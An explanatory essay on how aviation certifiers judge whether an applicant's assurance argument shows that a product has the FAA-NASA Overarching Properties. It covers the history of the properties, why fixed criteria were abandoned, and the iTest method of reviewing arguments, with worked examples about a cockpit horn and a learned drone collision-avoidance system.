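# Judging whether an assurance argument is sufficient when certification criteria are abstract properties

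## What does a certifier decide when the criteria are abstract properties?

Certification is the formal decision that a product is fit for a regulated use. An organisation that wants to put a new flight computer on an airliner (the applicant) sends evidence about it to an authority (the certifier), which approves or rejects it. In civil aviation the certifier is a regulator such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Usually the applicant and the certifier work from a published standard that lists what the applicant has to achieve. Some newer schemes instead specify only a few general properties that the finished product must have. The applicant chooses the evidence, so the certifier has to judge reasoning that no committee has vetted.

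The main example is the Overarching Properties, a set of three properties for aircraft systems. They grew out of a workshop the FAA held in December 2015, and a working group supported by the FAA and NASA settled their wording in April 2019.

### Approval by objectives

The usual standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which RTCA issued in December 2011. The FAA circular that recognises it, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), describes its contents as objectives for the software's life cycle, activities that can satisfy those objectives, and descriptions of the evidence that would show that they have been satisfied. An applicant who uses the standard must satisfy every objective that applies to the software's level and hand over the records.

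The level, generally called a development assurance level (DAL), is a grade from A to E based on the worst thing that could happen to the aircraft if the software misbehaved. The FAA sorts failure conditions into catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor and no safety effect, which correspond in order to levels A to E. Safety engineers set the level by studying the whole system, before anyone judges the software. Holloway and Graydon (2018) explain in *Explicate '78* that level A has the most rigorous objectives and level E has none.

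DO-178C rests on an implicit argument that software meeting its objectives is safe enough. Daw, Beecher and colleagues (2021) point out in *Overarching Properties as means of compliance* that a group of experts evaluated and accepted this argument when they made the standard, so the certifier only has to check whether the applicant's activities and records satisfy the objectives. With the Overarching Properties, the certifier has to evaluate the argument as well. Most users of DO-178C never see the reasoning behind it, and Holloway and Graydon found that reasoning difficult to discern when they tried to write out the standard's argument level by level.

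The FAA describes DO-178C as an acceptable means of showing compliance, "but not the only means". EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) lets an applicant propose an alternative if it meets the relevant requirements, ensures an equivalent level of software safety and receives the agency's approval.

Wasson and Holloway (2022), in *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)*, imagine a small unmanned aircraft that uses machine learning to choose its collision-avoidance manoeuvres. Ordinary software assurance usually includes testing against each written requirement and measuring how much of the code's structure the tests exercise, but both methods reveal much less about a learned system. Daw and Holloway write in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, a 2025 conference paper, that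 under a standard, the applicant and certifier negotiate how the applicant will meet fixed objectives. When a technology has no settled objectives, the applicant must also propose and defend them.

### The three properties

The official text appears in Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, a memorandum by a NASA engineer who belonged to the working group. The statements are these:

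- Intent requires that "The defined intended behavior is correct and complete with respect to the desired behavior."
- Correctness requires that the implementation be "correct with respect to its defined intended behavior, under foreseeable operating conditions".
- Innocuity requires that "Any part of the implementation that is not required by the defined intended behavior" should have "no unacceptable impact".

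The criteria get almost all their content from the definitions of their terms. The *desired behavior* is the "needs and constraints expressed by the stakeholders", including whatever the safety assessment identifies and whatever regulations demand. It exists in people's heads, and the *defined intended behavior* is the record of it, typically a set of written requirements. *Foreseeable operating conditions* are the conditions outside and inside the system during use, including "all known normal and abnormal conditions". An *unacceptable impact* is "an impact that compromises the safety assessment", where the safety assessment is the work of finding out how the product could contribute to harm and showing that the design deals with it. The *implementation* is the hardware or software up for approval.

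The vocabulary is deliberately awkward. Holloway explains that the group avoided "requirements", "validation" and "verification" because people tend to skip the definition of any word they think they already know. The three labels also carry no meaning, and Holloway says arbitrary names such as Angie, Deanna and Trish would have worked as well.

A hypothetical cockpit device shows how a system can have one property without another. The device sounds a horn when the cabin air pressure falls to the level found at 10,000 feet. Pilots, the airline, safety engineers and the regulator all help decide what it must do, and one of their requirements is that nobody could confuse the horn with other cockpit warnings. If the written specification gives the loudness and pressure threshold but omits that requirement, and the engineers build exactly what it describes, the device has Correctness but lacks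 Intent.

Suppose instead that the specification has been corrected, but the pressure sensor reads wrongly after a night parked at −30 °C, so the horn stays silent until 13,000 feet. The box now has Intent but lacks Correctness, because cold nights are a known condition and the box fails to do what its specification requires after one. People can disagree about which conditions count. Holloway warns against dismissing whatever seems very improbable, and also against demanding an answer to every circumstance anyone can imagine. He thinks history shows that the first mistake is more dangerous.

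Innocuity can fail even when the horn works perfectly. Suppose the maker bought a ready-made circuit board that includes a data logger nobody asked for. The logger sends bursts of messages down a data line that the box shares with the airspeed display, and the display lags. If the safety assessment relied on a prompt display, the logger compromises that assessment. A harmless logger would be acceptable, and this is much of the reason for having the property, since applicants often reuse components that do more than the job needs.

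Three further lists accompany the statements and definitions. Six *requisites* must exist before anyone can show possession: the defined intended behavior, the failure conditions, a record of the safety assessment, a record of the foreseeable operating conditions, the assigned DALs and the implementation itself. Two *assumptions* need only be mentioned, not justified: that the stakeholders know enough to express what they want, and that the properties do not cover the performance of the safety assessment.

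Eight *constraints* then limit what counts as a legitimate demonstration:

- The applicant must define a process for ensuring that the product has the properties, and follow it.
- The means of showing Intent must suit the DAL, with stronger means for higher levels.
- The applicant must define criteria for judging the artifacts (test reports, designs and the like) and show that these satisfy them, one by one and as a collection.
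- All artifacts must be under configuration management and change control.
- If the design proceeds in tiers, from specification down to code, the applicant must define and carry out a way of showing that the tiers agree with one another and with the defined intended behavior.
- The implementation must work correctly inside the integrated system or in a representative environment.
- Data for consistent manufacture and instructions for continued airworthiness must exist.
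- The safety assessment must address the entire implementation.

None of these lists changes what the properties mean. A horn box whose maker kept no change records might have all three properties, but the maker would have no permitted way to show it. Holloway (2022), in *The Overarching Properties & Overarching Properties Related Arguments Part 1*, expects that better assurance methods may eventually justify dropping some constraints, which would allow more ways to show the properties without changing them.

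### Quinn's answers and the two questions

In his memorandum, Holloway uses a thought experiment to separate what the properties mean from how to find out whether a product has them. On an imaginary planet, Earth*, an oracle called Quinn is never wrong about whether a statement is true. If Quinn says that some automated landing software is suitable for an aircraft, the certifier can approve it without reviewing any files.

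Then Quinn turns playful and refuses to answer the direct question. The certifier must ask instead whether the product possesses Intent, whether it possesses Correctness and whether it possesses Innocuity, and Quinn promises that three yeses make approval safe. The certifier on Earth* still needs no knowledge of how anyone built the software. They need not even know what the three words mean. (A "no" is less informative: Quinn adds that it does not prove the product unsuitable, only that the certifier should not approve it without learning more.)

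Quinn supplied two separate pieces of knowledge there, and a certifier on the real Earth has to get both some other way. Holloway labels them A and B:

- (A) The set of properties is sufficient, so that a product which truly has them all deserves approval.
- (B) This particular product has them all.

The question of whether the properties are worded adequately could be answered once for all products. Whether a particular product has those properties must be decided for each application. Someone who doubts that three short sentences could capture everything that matters about an aircraft system is raising the first question. Doubts about the horn box's cold-weather test data belong to the second, and rewording the properties would not resolve them.

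### Is the set sufficient?

Holloway acknowledges that the sufficiency of the three properties is an assumption that nobody has conclusively demonstrated. His main support for it is that, from the public unveiling in September 2016 onwards, the group challenged doubters to describe a product that has all three properties but also a flaw that should keep it off an aircraft. Nobody had done so by the time of the July 2019 memorandum. He calls this suggestive but not proof.

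How strongly the lack of a reported gap suggests that the set is sufficient depends on how good the search was. Suppose somebody starts at even odds that the set is sufficient. If a gap, had one existed, would have had a 90% chance of coming to light by 2019, then three years without one should raise their confidence from 50% to about 91%. If the chance was only 10%, their confidence should rise only to about 53%. The memorandum does not report how many people took up the challenge or how long they spent on it.

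We would also expect the challenge to go unanswered whatever the truth about aircraft. A critic has to name a flaw that would rightly block approval, but such a flaw will nearly always violate a regulation, a safety need or something else a stakeholder wants, and the definition of desired behavior already includes all of those. The product therefore lacks Intent if the specification omits the point, or Correctness if the specification includes it and the product falls short. The definitions are well drafted, but they make the challenge almost impossible to meet, so the lack of an answer is mostly evidence about the drafting.

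The harder cases involve flaws that nobody noticed. Suppose the specification requires the horn box to have a backup battery, and the battery can catch fire in a way that the safety assessment missed and no regulation or stakeholder anticipated. The specification accurately records everything that anybody wanted, and the box does all of it. Innocuity doesn't apply to the battery, because it covers only the parts that the specification does not require. On a literal reading, the box possesses all three properties even though it should not fly.

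A defender can fairly answer that the fault lies in the safety assessment, which the official text assumes is performed and leaves outside the properties. But A then means that the properties are sufficient *given* a sound safety assessment and stakeholders who know what they need. DO-178C has much the same dependence. Holloway and Graydon observed that its hidden argument places "foundational reliance" on a separate safety process and on the system requirements that the software team receives. A certifier who grants A is therefore also assuming that other people's work is sound, and should check that somebody is examining it.

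Holloway also argues that nobody ever proved the existing approach sufficient in the abstract. It has a long record of working, and perhaps the Overarching Properties need only build up a similar one. This seems right, but the existing record is hard to apply to a new scheme. Rushby (2016), a computer scientist at SRI International, said in a talk about the previous edition of the standard, "We don't really know why DO-178B worked". If it worked partly because engineers were cautious, or because designs changed slowly from one aircraft to the next, then a scheme that keeps the principles but lets the applicant choose new methods may not have the same success.

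So A remains a plausible assumption with conditions attached. Question B is the subject from here on.

### What the certifier has to judge

Without Quinn, nobody can be certain that a product has the properties, except perhaps in cases too simple to matter. The working group first tried to write fixed criteria for judging whether a product has them, but abandoned the criteria after case studies in 2018 exposed deficiencies. It decided instead to ask the applicant for an explicit argument.

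"Argument" is used here in its old philosophical sense of an attempt to convince somebody of a conclusion by reasoning from premises. *A Primer on Argument Assessment* (Holloway and Wasson, 2021) defines a small set of parts of an argument, which the horn box can illustrate.

| Part | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | The statement that the applicant wants the certifier to believe | The horn sounds whenever cabin pressure falls to the threshold |
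| Premise | A statement that the applicant thinks the certifier already believes, or will believe once shown support | The horn sounded in all 500 pressure-chamber tests, run between −40 °C and 55 °C |
| Reasoning | Why the premises should lead the certifier to believe the conclusion | Tests across the full range of operating conditions are a good guide to behaviour in service |
| Binding | A link from a term in the argument to the thing it refers to | "The horn" means part 12, software version 3.1; "operating conditions" means the list in a named document |
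| Defeater | A statement that may cause the certifier not to believe the conclusion | The tested boxes ran software version 3.0 |

The conclusion, the reasoning and at least one premise are essential. The binding also matters in this example, because without a stated version number nobody would notice that the tests were of older software. Holloway and Wasson introduce the parts with the ancient argument that Socrates is mortal because he is a man and all men are mortal. The only defeater they can find for it is that accepted wisdom about logic might be wrong. An engineering argument can fail in many more ways. For instance, the chamber might not reproduce the rate at which a real cabin loses pressure, or 500 tests might be too few for the DAL.

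An argument for a whole product consists of many smaller ones, with the conclusion of one serving as a premise of the next. The top-level claim is that the product possesses the Overarching Properties. It rests on separate claims for Intent, Correctness and Innocuity, each with its own support, down to premises that the certifier will accept without further argument. Wasson and Holloway call such a structure an Overarching Properties Related Argument, or OPRA. An argument is *cogent* if it rationally justifies believing its conclusion to the required standard of confidence, so the same argument could be good enough for a reading light but not for an autopilot.

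Wasson and Holloway also separate the argument from the *assurance case*, a term that people in the field use inconsistently. The assurance case, usually called a safety case when the claim is about safety, is the package that goes to the certifier. It contains the argument and may also contain test reports, design documents, plans and explanatory text. A certifier can find every document present, signed and up to date, and still have no good reason to believe that the horn will sound after a cold night. Any such reason depends on the argument, so the certifier has to decide whether the argument is cogent.

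## Why were fixed criteria for judging the properties abandoned?

The working group originally planned to publish the three properties in one document with criteria for judging whether a product has them, rather than ask applicants for arguments. It spent most of 2017 and 2018 trying to write those criteria.

### The working group from 2015 to 2022

The FAA chose the participants for the December 2015 workshop, seeking people from many technical disciplines and several countries, with differing views on assurance. Daw and Holloway describe the workshop's aim as generalising the existing assurance objectives into a small set of "meta-objectives". The group later dropped that name because, Holloway explains, it encouraged people to compare the properties with the objectives in DO-178C. He insists that the two are not alike in any meaningful sense.

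The group developed a set of three properties at two more invitation-only meetings in 2016 and presented them at a public workshop in Richardson, Texas, that September. The workshop included talks, but the handout contained only the text of the properties, with no written explanation. Holloway reports that some attendees were angry and others were eager to start, and enough were keen that the work continued.

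The group then tried two kinds of criteria. *Direct* criteria are for judging whether a particular product, such as the horn box, has a property such as Correctness. *Indirect* criteria are for judging whether the applicant's proposed process would produce products that have it. A direct criterion for the horn might require a successful test in every operating condition on the maker's list. An indirect one might require someone outside the design team to compare the specification with what pilots and safety engineers asked for. Indirect criteria are attractive because a certifier could apply them before the product exists and rely on the result again for the next product, but a careful process can still produce a bad box.

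A European research project, RESSAC (Re-Engineering and Streamlining the Standards for Avionics Certification), ran the case studies. According to the project's public repository, IRT Saint Exupéry's *RESSAC_Use_Case*, the project came from the same FAA initiative that led to the workshop. The main test bed was a small demonstrator drone, the µXAV. In June 2017 the team uploaded extracts from the European safety rules for large aeroplanes as the starting point for the drone's safety case. According to IRT Saint Exupéry, the material was meant to help assess the properties and their criteria as a candidate means of compliance with rule 25.1309, which requires, among other things, that equipment perform as intended under the aircraft's operating conditions. This use is demanding because an applicant who relies on a means of compliance needs it to settle whether they have met the rule.

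The studies finished in the summer of 2018 and identified deficiencies in both the direct and the indirect criteria. Holloway reports this conclusion without explaining what the deficiencies were, which criteria failed, or whether better drafting could have fixed them, and Daw and Holloway add no detail in 2025. Several RESSAC members also belonged to the working group and had no obvious interest in undermining its work, which makes the conclusion a little more believable, though it remains unexplained.

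The group then split its planned document. It published the properties alone in 2019, and its guidance on evaluation appeared in January 2022 as Wasson and Holloway's introduction to constructing and assessing arguments.

### Why such criteria are hard to write

The horn box suggests what may have gone wrong. The criterion "tests cover the foreseeable operating conditions" suits almost any product, but it nearly restates the property. A certifier who applies it must still decide whether 500 pressure-chamber tests cover the conditions, which is most of what they needed help with. Anyone can check a more specific criterion, such as "at least 500 tests, spread across the listed temperatures", but it prescribes a method, which the properties were supposed to leave open. The number makes no sense for a collision-avoidance system that learned its behaviour from data, or for software whose maker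 has proved it correct mathematically.

The regulators met the same difficulty in a separate project. In June 2019 EASA and the FAA set up a task force to write criteria for judging whole standards from other industries, so that a component built to the car industry's ISO 26262, for example, might be usable on an aircraft. EASA and FAA's *Criteria for accepting alternative standards to ED-12C/DO-178C and ED-80/DO-254* (2023) describes how the task force identified what engineers do in each process in the existing aviation standards, what that activity is meant to achieve, and why that result is wanted. The intended result became a criterion, and the reason for wanting it became the rationale. The task force produced twenty criteria, each with a list of more specific points to evaluate, graded by safety level.

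The task force found that choosing the level of abstraction was the most challenging part. The criteria had to be general enough to admit unfamiliar standards and specific enough to expose an inadequate one. The task force succeeded, and a trial on ISO 26262 went well, so abstract criteria can work. But its job was easier because it could extract its criteria from standards with a long record of use, and because it excluded artificial intelligence and machine learning.

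EASA and FAA's *Abstraction Layer* Report #3 (2024) also warned against the use that the Overarching Properties group had in mind. It says that authorities are not expected to apply the twenty criteria when certifying a specific product, because this "may lead to a non-standardized assessment and outcome". The regulators give that reason in a single sentence and cite no trial in which assessors disagreed. Still, if they expect uneven results from twenty criteria with written rationales and a user guide, criteria for three much more abstract properties would probably have produced uneven results too.

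One response is to make the properties more specific for each technology. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) calls them "too abstract to constitute an actionable and complete means of compliance" and describes an opportunity to derive a set of properties for machine learning. Daw and Holloway are wary of where this leads, and object to attempts to map the Overarching Properties straight onto qualities such as robustness, explainability or generalisation (how well a learned system handles inputs it did not meet in training). A certifier who treated generalisation as a single item to check would miss what each of the three properties requires. Under Intent, the applicant has to state how much generalisation the product needs. Correctness then requires evidence that the product generalises that well, and reasons to think the chosen tests can show it. Since nobody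 can list every possible input, the applicant must also explain under Innocuity why the system stays safe outside the tested range.

A paper from inside RESSAC shows how easily an assurance case can turn back into a list. Berthon, in *A Structured Assurance Case for Commercial Off-The-Shelf (COTS) Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)*, deals with ready-made electronics like the circuit board in the horn box. He starts from four attributes that the part should have: a known intended function, suitable behaviour at its interfaces, safe functioning once installed, and adequate technical performance. Four attributes form six pairs, and he turns each pair into a property. The first pair, for instance, gives the property that the part's defined function matches its expected purpose and interface needs. (All six of his original attributes would have given fifteen properties.) He then suggests evidence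 for every attribute and property at each assurance level:

| Level | Items for the attributes | Items for the properties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| D | the company's own process | 0 | no fixed number |

Berthon gives no reason why eighteen items are enough at level A, or why a part at level B, where a failure would be hazardous, no longer needs a separate record of the safety requirements assigned to it. He presents the case as generic and says that a real part needs its own evidence. Counting the items would be convenient, but a certifier who did only that would be trusting Berthon's judgment about parts Berthon had never seen.

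### Four ways to evaluate a product

In 2018 Holloway compared four ways of evaluating whether a product has the properties: an assurance case, criteria that vary with the applicant, reliance on the applicant's process, and an approved list. They differ in how flexible they are, what they cost the first time and how repeatable the results would be. For the horn box, the trade-offs would probably look something like this:

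- With an assurance case, the maker may use any evidence it can defend. The first case costs both sides a lot because they start with nothing agreed, and two certifiers could read the same case and disagree.
- With criteria that vary by applicant, the maker and the certifier settle what will count for this company and then check the box against it. The checking is repeatable once they agree, but a competitor with a similar horn might face different criteria.
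- If the certifier relies on the applicant's process, the first examination of the company is expensive and the tenth product is cheap. A maker that switches from ordinary code to machine learning would have to reopen the question.
- An approved list is the cheapest for a newcomer and the most repeatable, since everyone picks from the same methods. It offers nothing to a maker whose method is missing from it, and somebody has to pay for getting each method listed.

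DO-178C works much like an approved list with a single entry for software, and the EASA and FAA task force was looking for a way to add more. The Overarching Properties group took the opposite approach and accepted poor repeatability in exchange for flexibility. It still kept parts of the alternatives. The constraints on how an applicant may show possession of the properties include a defined process and defined criteria for judging the artifacts. But the applicant writes those criteria and has to defend them as part of the case.

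### What checklists do well

Daw and Holloway use "checklist" to mean any method of compliance based on meeting goals fixed beforehand. They grant that checklists are efficient and effective where people agree on both the objectives and how to achieve them, as they usually do in mature fields with stable technology.

With fixed criteria, an applicant knows the objectives and can estimate the cost of approval before it designs anything. Under an argument-based scheme, the horn's maker might pay for 500 chamber tests and then learn that the certifier doesn't accept chamber tests as a guide to behaviour in flight. Early meetings reduce this risk but can't remove it, because someone may still raise a good objection late.

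Fixed objectives also make equal treatment easier. Two companies with similar products can compare what the authority demanded of them, and a company that met every objective has firm grounds for complaint if the authority refuses approval. With free-form arguments, approval might go to the company with the more persuasive writer. The regulators' worry about non-standardised outcomes also concerns equal treatment.

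Reviewers also need much less training to check that a test record exists, covers each requirement and carries the right signatures than to decide whether an unfamiliar kind of evidence supports a claim about safety. An authority with hundreds of applications and few specialists could reasonably prefer a scheme that ordinary staff can apply consistently.

Daw and Holloway do not dispute any of this for familiar technology. Their point that applicants must also defend the objectives applies only where nobody has agreed on any. For a learned collision-avoidance system, nobody has settled how often it may choose a poor manoeuvre in a situation absent from its training data, so the company has to propose a figure and defend it before anyone can say which tests would be enough. A checklist written at that point would contain a guess at that figure. This seems right to me for new technology, but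 it gives no reason to abandon checklists for an ordinary flight computer, and Daw and Holloway don't suggest doing so.

### Where the judgment goes

A checklist is no more objective than the judgment of the people who wrote it. The unstated argument that Holloway and Graydon reconstructed from DO-178C, in the Explicate '78 project, is good evidence of this. The standard's committee had already accepted that argument, and everyone who uses the standard inherits the decision.

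Even so, the certifier still has to judge some things, such as whether a particular review was thorough or a particular test adequate. *A formal experiment to assess the efficacy of certification standards* (2014) describes a standard as specifying the expected content of the certification argument, which the authorities then assess. The paper leaves that assessment out of its mathematical model because it "involves human issues".

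Moving most of the judgment to a committee has advantages. A committee can take years over a question that a single certifier has to answer in weeks, and many outsiders can criticise the result. But a bad objective affects every product approved under the standard, whereas a certifier who wrongly accepts one argument affects only one product.

The committee also has to set the objectives before it sees the products. That works while new products resemble the ones its members had in mind, but when they don't, users need to know why each objective is there. For example, an applicant with a machine-learned system could fully meet an objective for how much of the code the tests exercise and still learn very little about how the system behaves.

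Checklists can follow arguments, and the regulators' plan for adopting outside standards works roughly this way. An authority first agrees an approach for individual pilot projects, then drafts common guidance from what it learned, tries that guidance on further projects, and publishes it as an accepted means of compliance once it is confident enough. Daw and Holloway similarly think automation could help assemble assurance cases after experience has validated the means of compliance. Certifiers on the earliest projects have no such help, but Wasson and Holloway's 2022 guide gives them questions to ask about the applicant's argument in place of the criteria that failed.

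## How does a reviewer test an assurance argument step by step?

The questions in Wasson and Holloway's 2022 guide build on a general method from the primer they published a few months earlier. The method starts from the smallest unit, an *atomic argument*, which is one conclusion and the premises and reasoning that directly support it. Several linked atomic arguments form a *compound argument*, and every OPRA is compound.

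The reviewer follows a procedure that Holloway and Wasson call iTest:

1. Isolate one atomic argument.
2. Interrogate it with four questions, about its Syntax, its Premises, its Reasoning, and whether saying Yes to the conclusion is justified. The initials spell SPRY.
3. Iterate until no atomic argument remains untested.
4. Integrate the results into a verdict on the whole.

Reviewers can test the argument in any order, so some will start with the top-level claim and others with the test results at the bottom. Holloway and Wasson based the method on long-established philosophical work on argument and deliberately ignored what assurance-case researchers had added to that work. They offered the method as suitable for a trial and did not claim that anyone had used it on a real project.

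### The four questions

In the Syntax step, the reviewer checks only the argument's form. The argument must have a single conclusion, some stated reasoning and at least one premise. The conclusion, premises and any defeaters must be propositions, meaning statements that can be true or false. "Testing must reveal no errors" is an instruction, so the reviewer might change it to "Testing reveals no errors" and continue. Every unfamiliar term and outside document needs a binding. If the argument has no stated reasoning, the reviewer returns it to the author.

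Holloway and Wasson expect different reviewers to reach the same answer about syntax, but their own exercises suggest that this takes some practice. In a 2021 exercise, an argument cites an out-of-date version of a document. The fictional reviewer, Ashley, passes the syntax and only later rejects the document as irrelevant. In the 2022 guide, Ashley fails the syntax of an argument with much the same fault. Ashley rejects both arguments in the end, so the inconsistency does not affect the outcome here.

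Each premise must then be believable and relevant. A premise is relevant if believing it makes the conclusion at least slightly more likely. For instance, California's larger land area does not help show that it has more inhabitants than New York, unless somebody also argues that larger states have more people. An irrelevant premise usually does little harm, because the reviewer can ignore it and check whether the others are enough.

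Irrelevant reasoning usually ruins the argument. The author has to write the reasoning down, which makes some bad arguments hard to state. For example, someone might argue that Joe must be an excellent baseball player because he plays on an excellent team. They would struggle to fill in the "reasoning" line without revealing their mistaken assumption that each part shares the qualities of the whole.

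The reasoning must also agree with current knowledge, which can change. If an accident investigation shows that two faults can occur together, reasoning that dismisses the combination as too unlikely is no longer acceptable. An argument that was cogent when it was approved can therefore stop being cogent years later, even if no one has changed it.

For the last question, the reviewer needs to know how much confidence the decision requires and judge whether the argument provides it. Holloway and Wasson borrow an example from American law. Jeremiah has picked a whole number from 1 to 20, and the conclusion is that his number is below 12. If all numbers are equally likely, the chance is 11 in 20, or 55%. This meets the civil standard of "more likely than not" but falls far short of "beyond a reasonable doubt", so the argument is cogent in a civil court but not in a criminal one.

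### Where demands for support stop

A reviewer could ask for support for every premise, then for support for that support, and never finish. Holloway and Wasson deal with this by listing six ways a premise can count as believable.

| Why the premise counts as believable | Example | What happens to the demand for support | What the reviewer trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Practically everyone accepts it | 28 is greater than 0 | It stops | Common knowledge |
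| (b) Specialists in the field accept it | Compilers are not free of errors | It stops | The specialists' consensus |
| (c) Another argument supports it | The product possesses Intent | It moves down to that argument's premises | Nothing for long: the reviewer assumes the premise only until they test the other argument |
| (d) Outside documents or results support it, and the field accepts them as sufficient | A named plan specifies the test methods | It stops at the document | The document, and the field's view of what such documents can establish |
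| (e) Support of type (c) or (d) will arrive later | A test report that nobody has written yet | It waits, but not beyond the final assessment | The applicant's promise |
| (f) It is a labelled assumption that all stakeholders accept | The device will not be used underwater | It stops by agreement | The stakeholders' judgment |

By the final assessment, every chain of support must end in general knowledge, specialist consensus, accepted documents or an agreed assumption. All four depend on people having accepted something, which is reasonable because a certifier cannot re-establish the principles of aeronautics for every application. But this dependence makes the method hardest to use where the Overarching Properties are most needed. Specialists have had decades to agree on what a test report for ordinary flight software can establish, but they have no comparable agreement about learned systems,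 so the applicant needs more steps of argument to reach something the reviewer already believes.

The alternative is to persuade the stakeholders to accept the awkward premise as an assumption. Nothing in the list prevents an applicant from offering "the training data are representative" as an assumption, even though someone could check whether it is true. Every stakeholder must agree to an assumption, so the certifier can refuse it, and should refuse whenever evidence could show whether it is true.

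### Integrating the results

While testing an atomic argument, the reviewer must assume that any premise with its own supporting argument is true, even if they have already found the supporting argument weak. They account for that weakness only at the Integrate stage, where they take the conclusion of each failed argument, mark it as not believable wherever another argument uses it as a premise, and judge those arguments again. They repeat this until no further argument fails.

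Wasson and Holloway give an exercise with eight atomic arguments about the drone subsystem that chooses collision-avoidance manoeuvres. Ashley tests each argument separately, and six pass and two fail. The first failing argument is meant to show that the subsystem matches its specification, but its reasoning breaks one of the official constraints. The second is meant to show that the specification covers the foreseeable operating conditions. Its only premise is that the specification covers all the conditions listed for the subsystem's predecessor, and nobody has explained how those conditions relate to the foreseeable ones.

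Both conclusions are premises of the argument for Correctness, so that argument fails too, and the top-level argument fails with it. The argument for Intent, the two arguments that support it, and (provisionally) the argument for Innocuity pass, so the applicant knows which parts to repair.

If every atomic argument passes, the reviewer also asks whether every path ends in premises they believe. Holloway and Wasson suggest the shortcut of checking the category of every premise that is not also the conclusion of another argument, but this would miss a circular argument. If A supports B and B supports A, each is the conclusion of another argument, so the reviewer would check neither. A reviewer who instead followed the path to see where it ends would find the circle, because the path never ends.

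A reviewer who is slightly unsure of each of thirty steps in an argument may have good reason to be very unsure of its conclusion, but iTest has no step for combining those doubts.

An argument can also be too large to follow. In Wasson and Holloway's experience, people can follow a compound argument of tens of atomic arguments, or perhaps a few hundred if it is carefully managed. They also warn about diagrams in which one conclusion rests on a long row of "premises" that point straight to evidence with no reasoning. They call such a diagram a graphical checklist, and a reviewer should treat it as a checklist.

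### What the Overarching Properties add

An OPRA goes through the same procedure with a few extra checks, which come from the parts of the official text:

- **Definitions.** The applicant's bindings must agree with the official definitions. An applicant cannot redefine "foreseeable operating conditions" to mean good weather.
- **Requisites.** The argument must point to the actual records that have to exist, such as the safety assessment and the list of operating conditions.
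- **Assumptions.** The reviewer accepts the two official assumptions without support. They should not demand an argument that the stakeholders know what they need, or that the safety engineers followed a sound process.
- **Constraints.** The reviewer checks the reasoning and the final Yes against the eight constraints, and asks at the Integrate stage whether the whole argument satisfies them all.

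The reviewer tests the argument mainly by checking it against the constraints. Some constraints rarely call for an argument. For configuration management, a reference to the company's established procedure is normally enough. Failure to meet others can be reason to reject an argument. In one exercise, the applicant argues that the subsystem is correct because it performed correctly in a simulator, but the simulator was built for a different aircraft. The reviewer should reject this argument because the constraints require a representative environment. The reviewer should also reject an argument that relies on a safety assessment of only part of the implementation.

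Wasson and Holloway say they based these consequences on intuition and experience because there were no real case studies. They decline to guess at the consequences of the constraint on tiers of design, which they consider the most complicated of the eight constraints. The faulty reasoning in their eight-part exercise violates this same constraint. They state only that the violation exists, so a reviewer who studies the exercise will not learn how to recognise one.

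### One argument that passes and one that fails

The 2022 guide sketches an atomic argument about how to verify the learned manoeuvre subsystem. It concludes that a probabilistic method, P, is fit for verifying the subsystem's collision-avoidance performance. Its two premises are that P has property X and that it has property Y. The reasoning is that "fit for verification purpose" is defined as having X and Y. Wasson and Holloway leave X and Y for machine-learning research to specify, and they don't assess the argument. The details that follow are invented.

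Suppose the specification allows at most one failed manoeuvre in 10,000 encounters with other aircraft. P simulates encounters and passes the subsystem only if no manoeuvre fails. X is the claim that the simulated encounters represent the conditions in which the drone will fly. Y is the claim that P runs enough independent encounters to support the permitted failure rate. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of no failures in 30,000 encounters would be (1 − 0.0001)^30,000, or about 5%. So 30,000 encounters without a failure would give 95% statistical confidence that the rate is no higher than permitted.

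A second applicant also runs 30,000 encounters but replaces X with repeatability, meaning that another team gets the same result when it repeats the trials. The encounters come from a simulator built for airliners at cruising altitude, but the drone flies much lower.

| Question | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Is the syntax proper? | Yes. Current, named documents define the subsystem, P, "fit" and the operating conditions | Yes. The form is identical |
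| Are the premises believable? | Yes. A separate argument, which compares the simulated encounters with recorded traffic, supports X. The test procedure establishes Y | Yes. Matching results from two teams establish repeatability. The test procedure establishes Y |
| Are the premises relevant? | Yes. Each makes it more likely that P is fit | Yes. Erratic results would make P less useful |
| Is the reasoning relevant? | Yes. It applies the definition of a term in the conclusion | Yes, for the same reason |
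| Does the reasoning agree with current knowledge and the constraints? | Yes, if specialists agree that X and Y make such a method fit | No. Repeating the wrong encounters reveals little about the right ones, and the constraints require a representative environment |
| Is the required confidence known? | Yes. Suppose the authority has set it for this DAL | Yes |
| Does the argument reach it? | Yes, if the reviewer looks for plausible defeaters and the applicant can answer them all | No. The low-altitude encounters that the drone will meet may never occur in the simulator |

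The second applicant's premises are true and relevant, and its paperwork is perfect. But the applicant could repair the argument only by running new trials in a suitable simulator.

The first applicant's pass is provisional. If the comparison with recorded traffic is poor, X loses its support and P is no longer shown to be fit. The reviewer would then have to reconsider whether the verification methods are acceptable, whether the subsystem matches its specification, and finally whether it possesses Correctness. The 95% describes the failure rate on the assumption that the simulated encounters are representative, so it doesn't measure this risk.

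The example also shows a weakness in the method. Each applicant chose its own definition of "fit", so each could reach the conclusion "by definition", and the engineering question of whether these two properties make a test method good enough ended up in a binding. Under Syntax, the reviewer checks that a definition exists but not whether it is a good one. Only one of the later checks would expose the problem with the second applicant's definition, and a hurried reviewer could easily accept an appeal to a definition without questioning it.

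It would be safer to ask both applicants to add the premise "any method with these two properties is fit for this purpose" and show why it is believable. Because the technology is new, they probably could not appeal to general knowledge or specialist consensus, and would have to argue for the premise.

### Confidence arguments

Some of a reviewer's questions are about the argument rather than the aircraft. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, finds an example in DO-178C's objectives for reviewing a program's high-level requirements. Two of the objectives establish that these requirements match what the larger system needs. He thinks some of the other five serve a different purpose. For example, one is that the requirements be verifiable. Verifiable requirements can still be the wrong ones, but reviewers can check them more reliably, so meeting this objective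 gives us more reason to trust the results for the first two.

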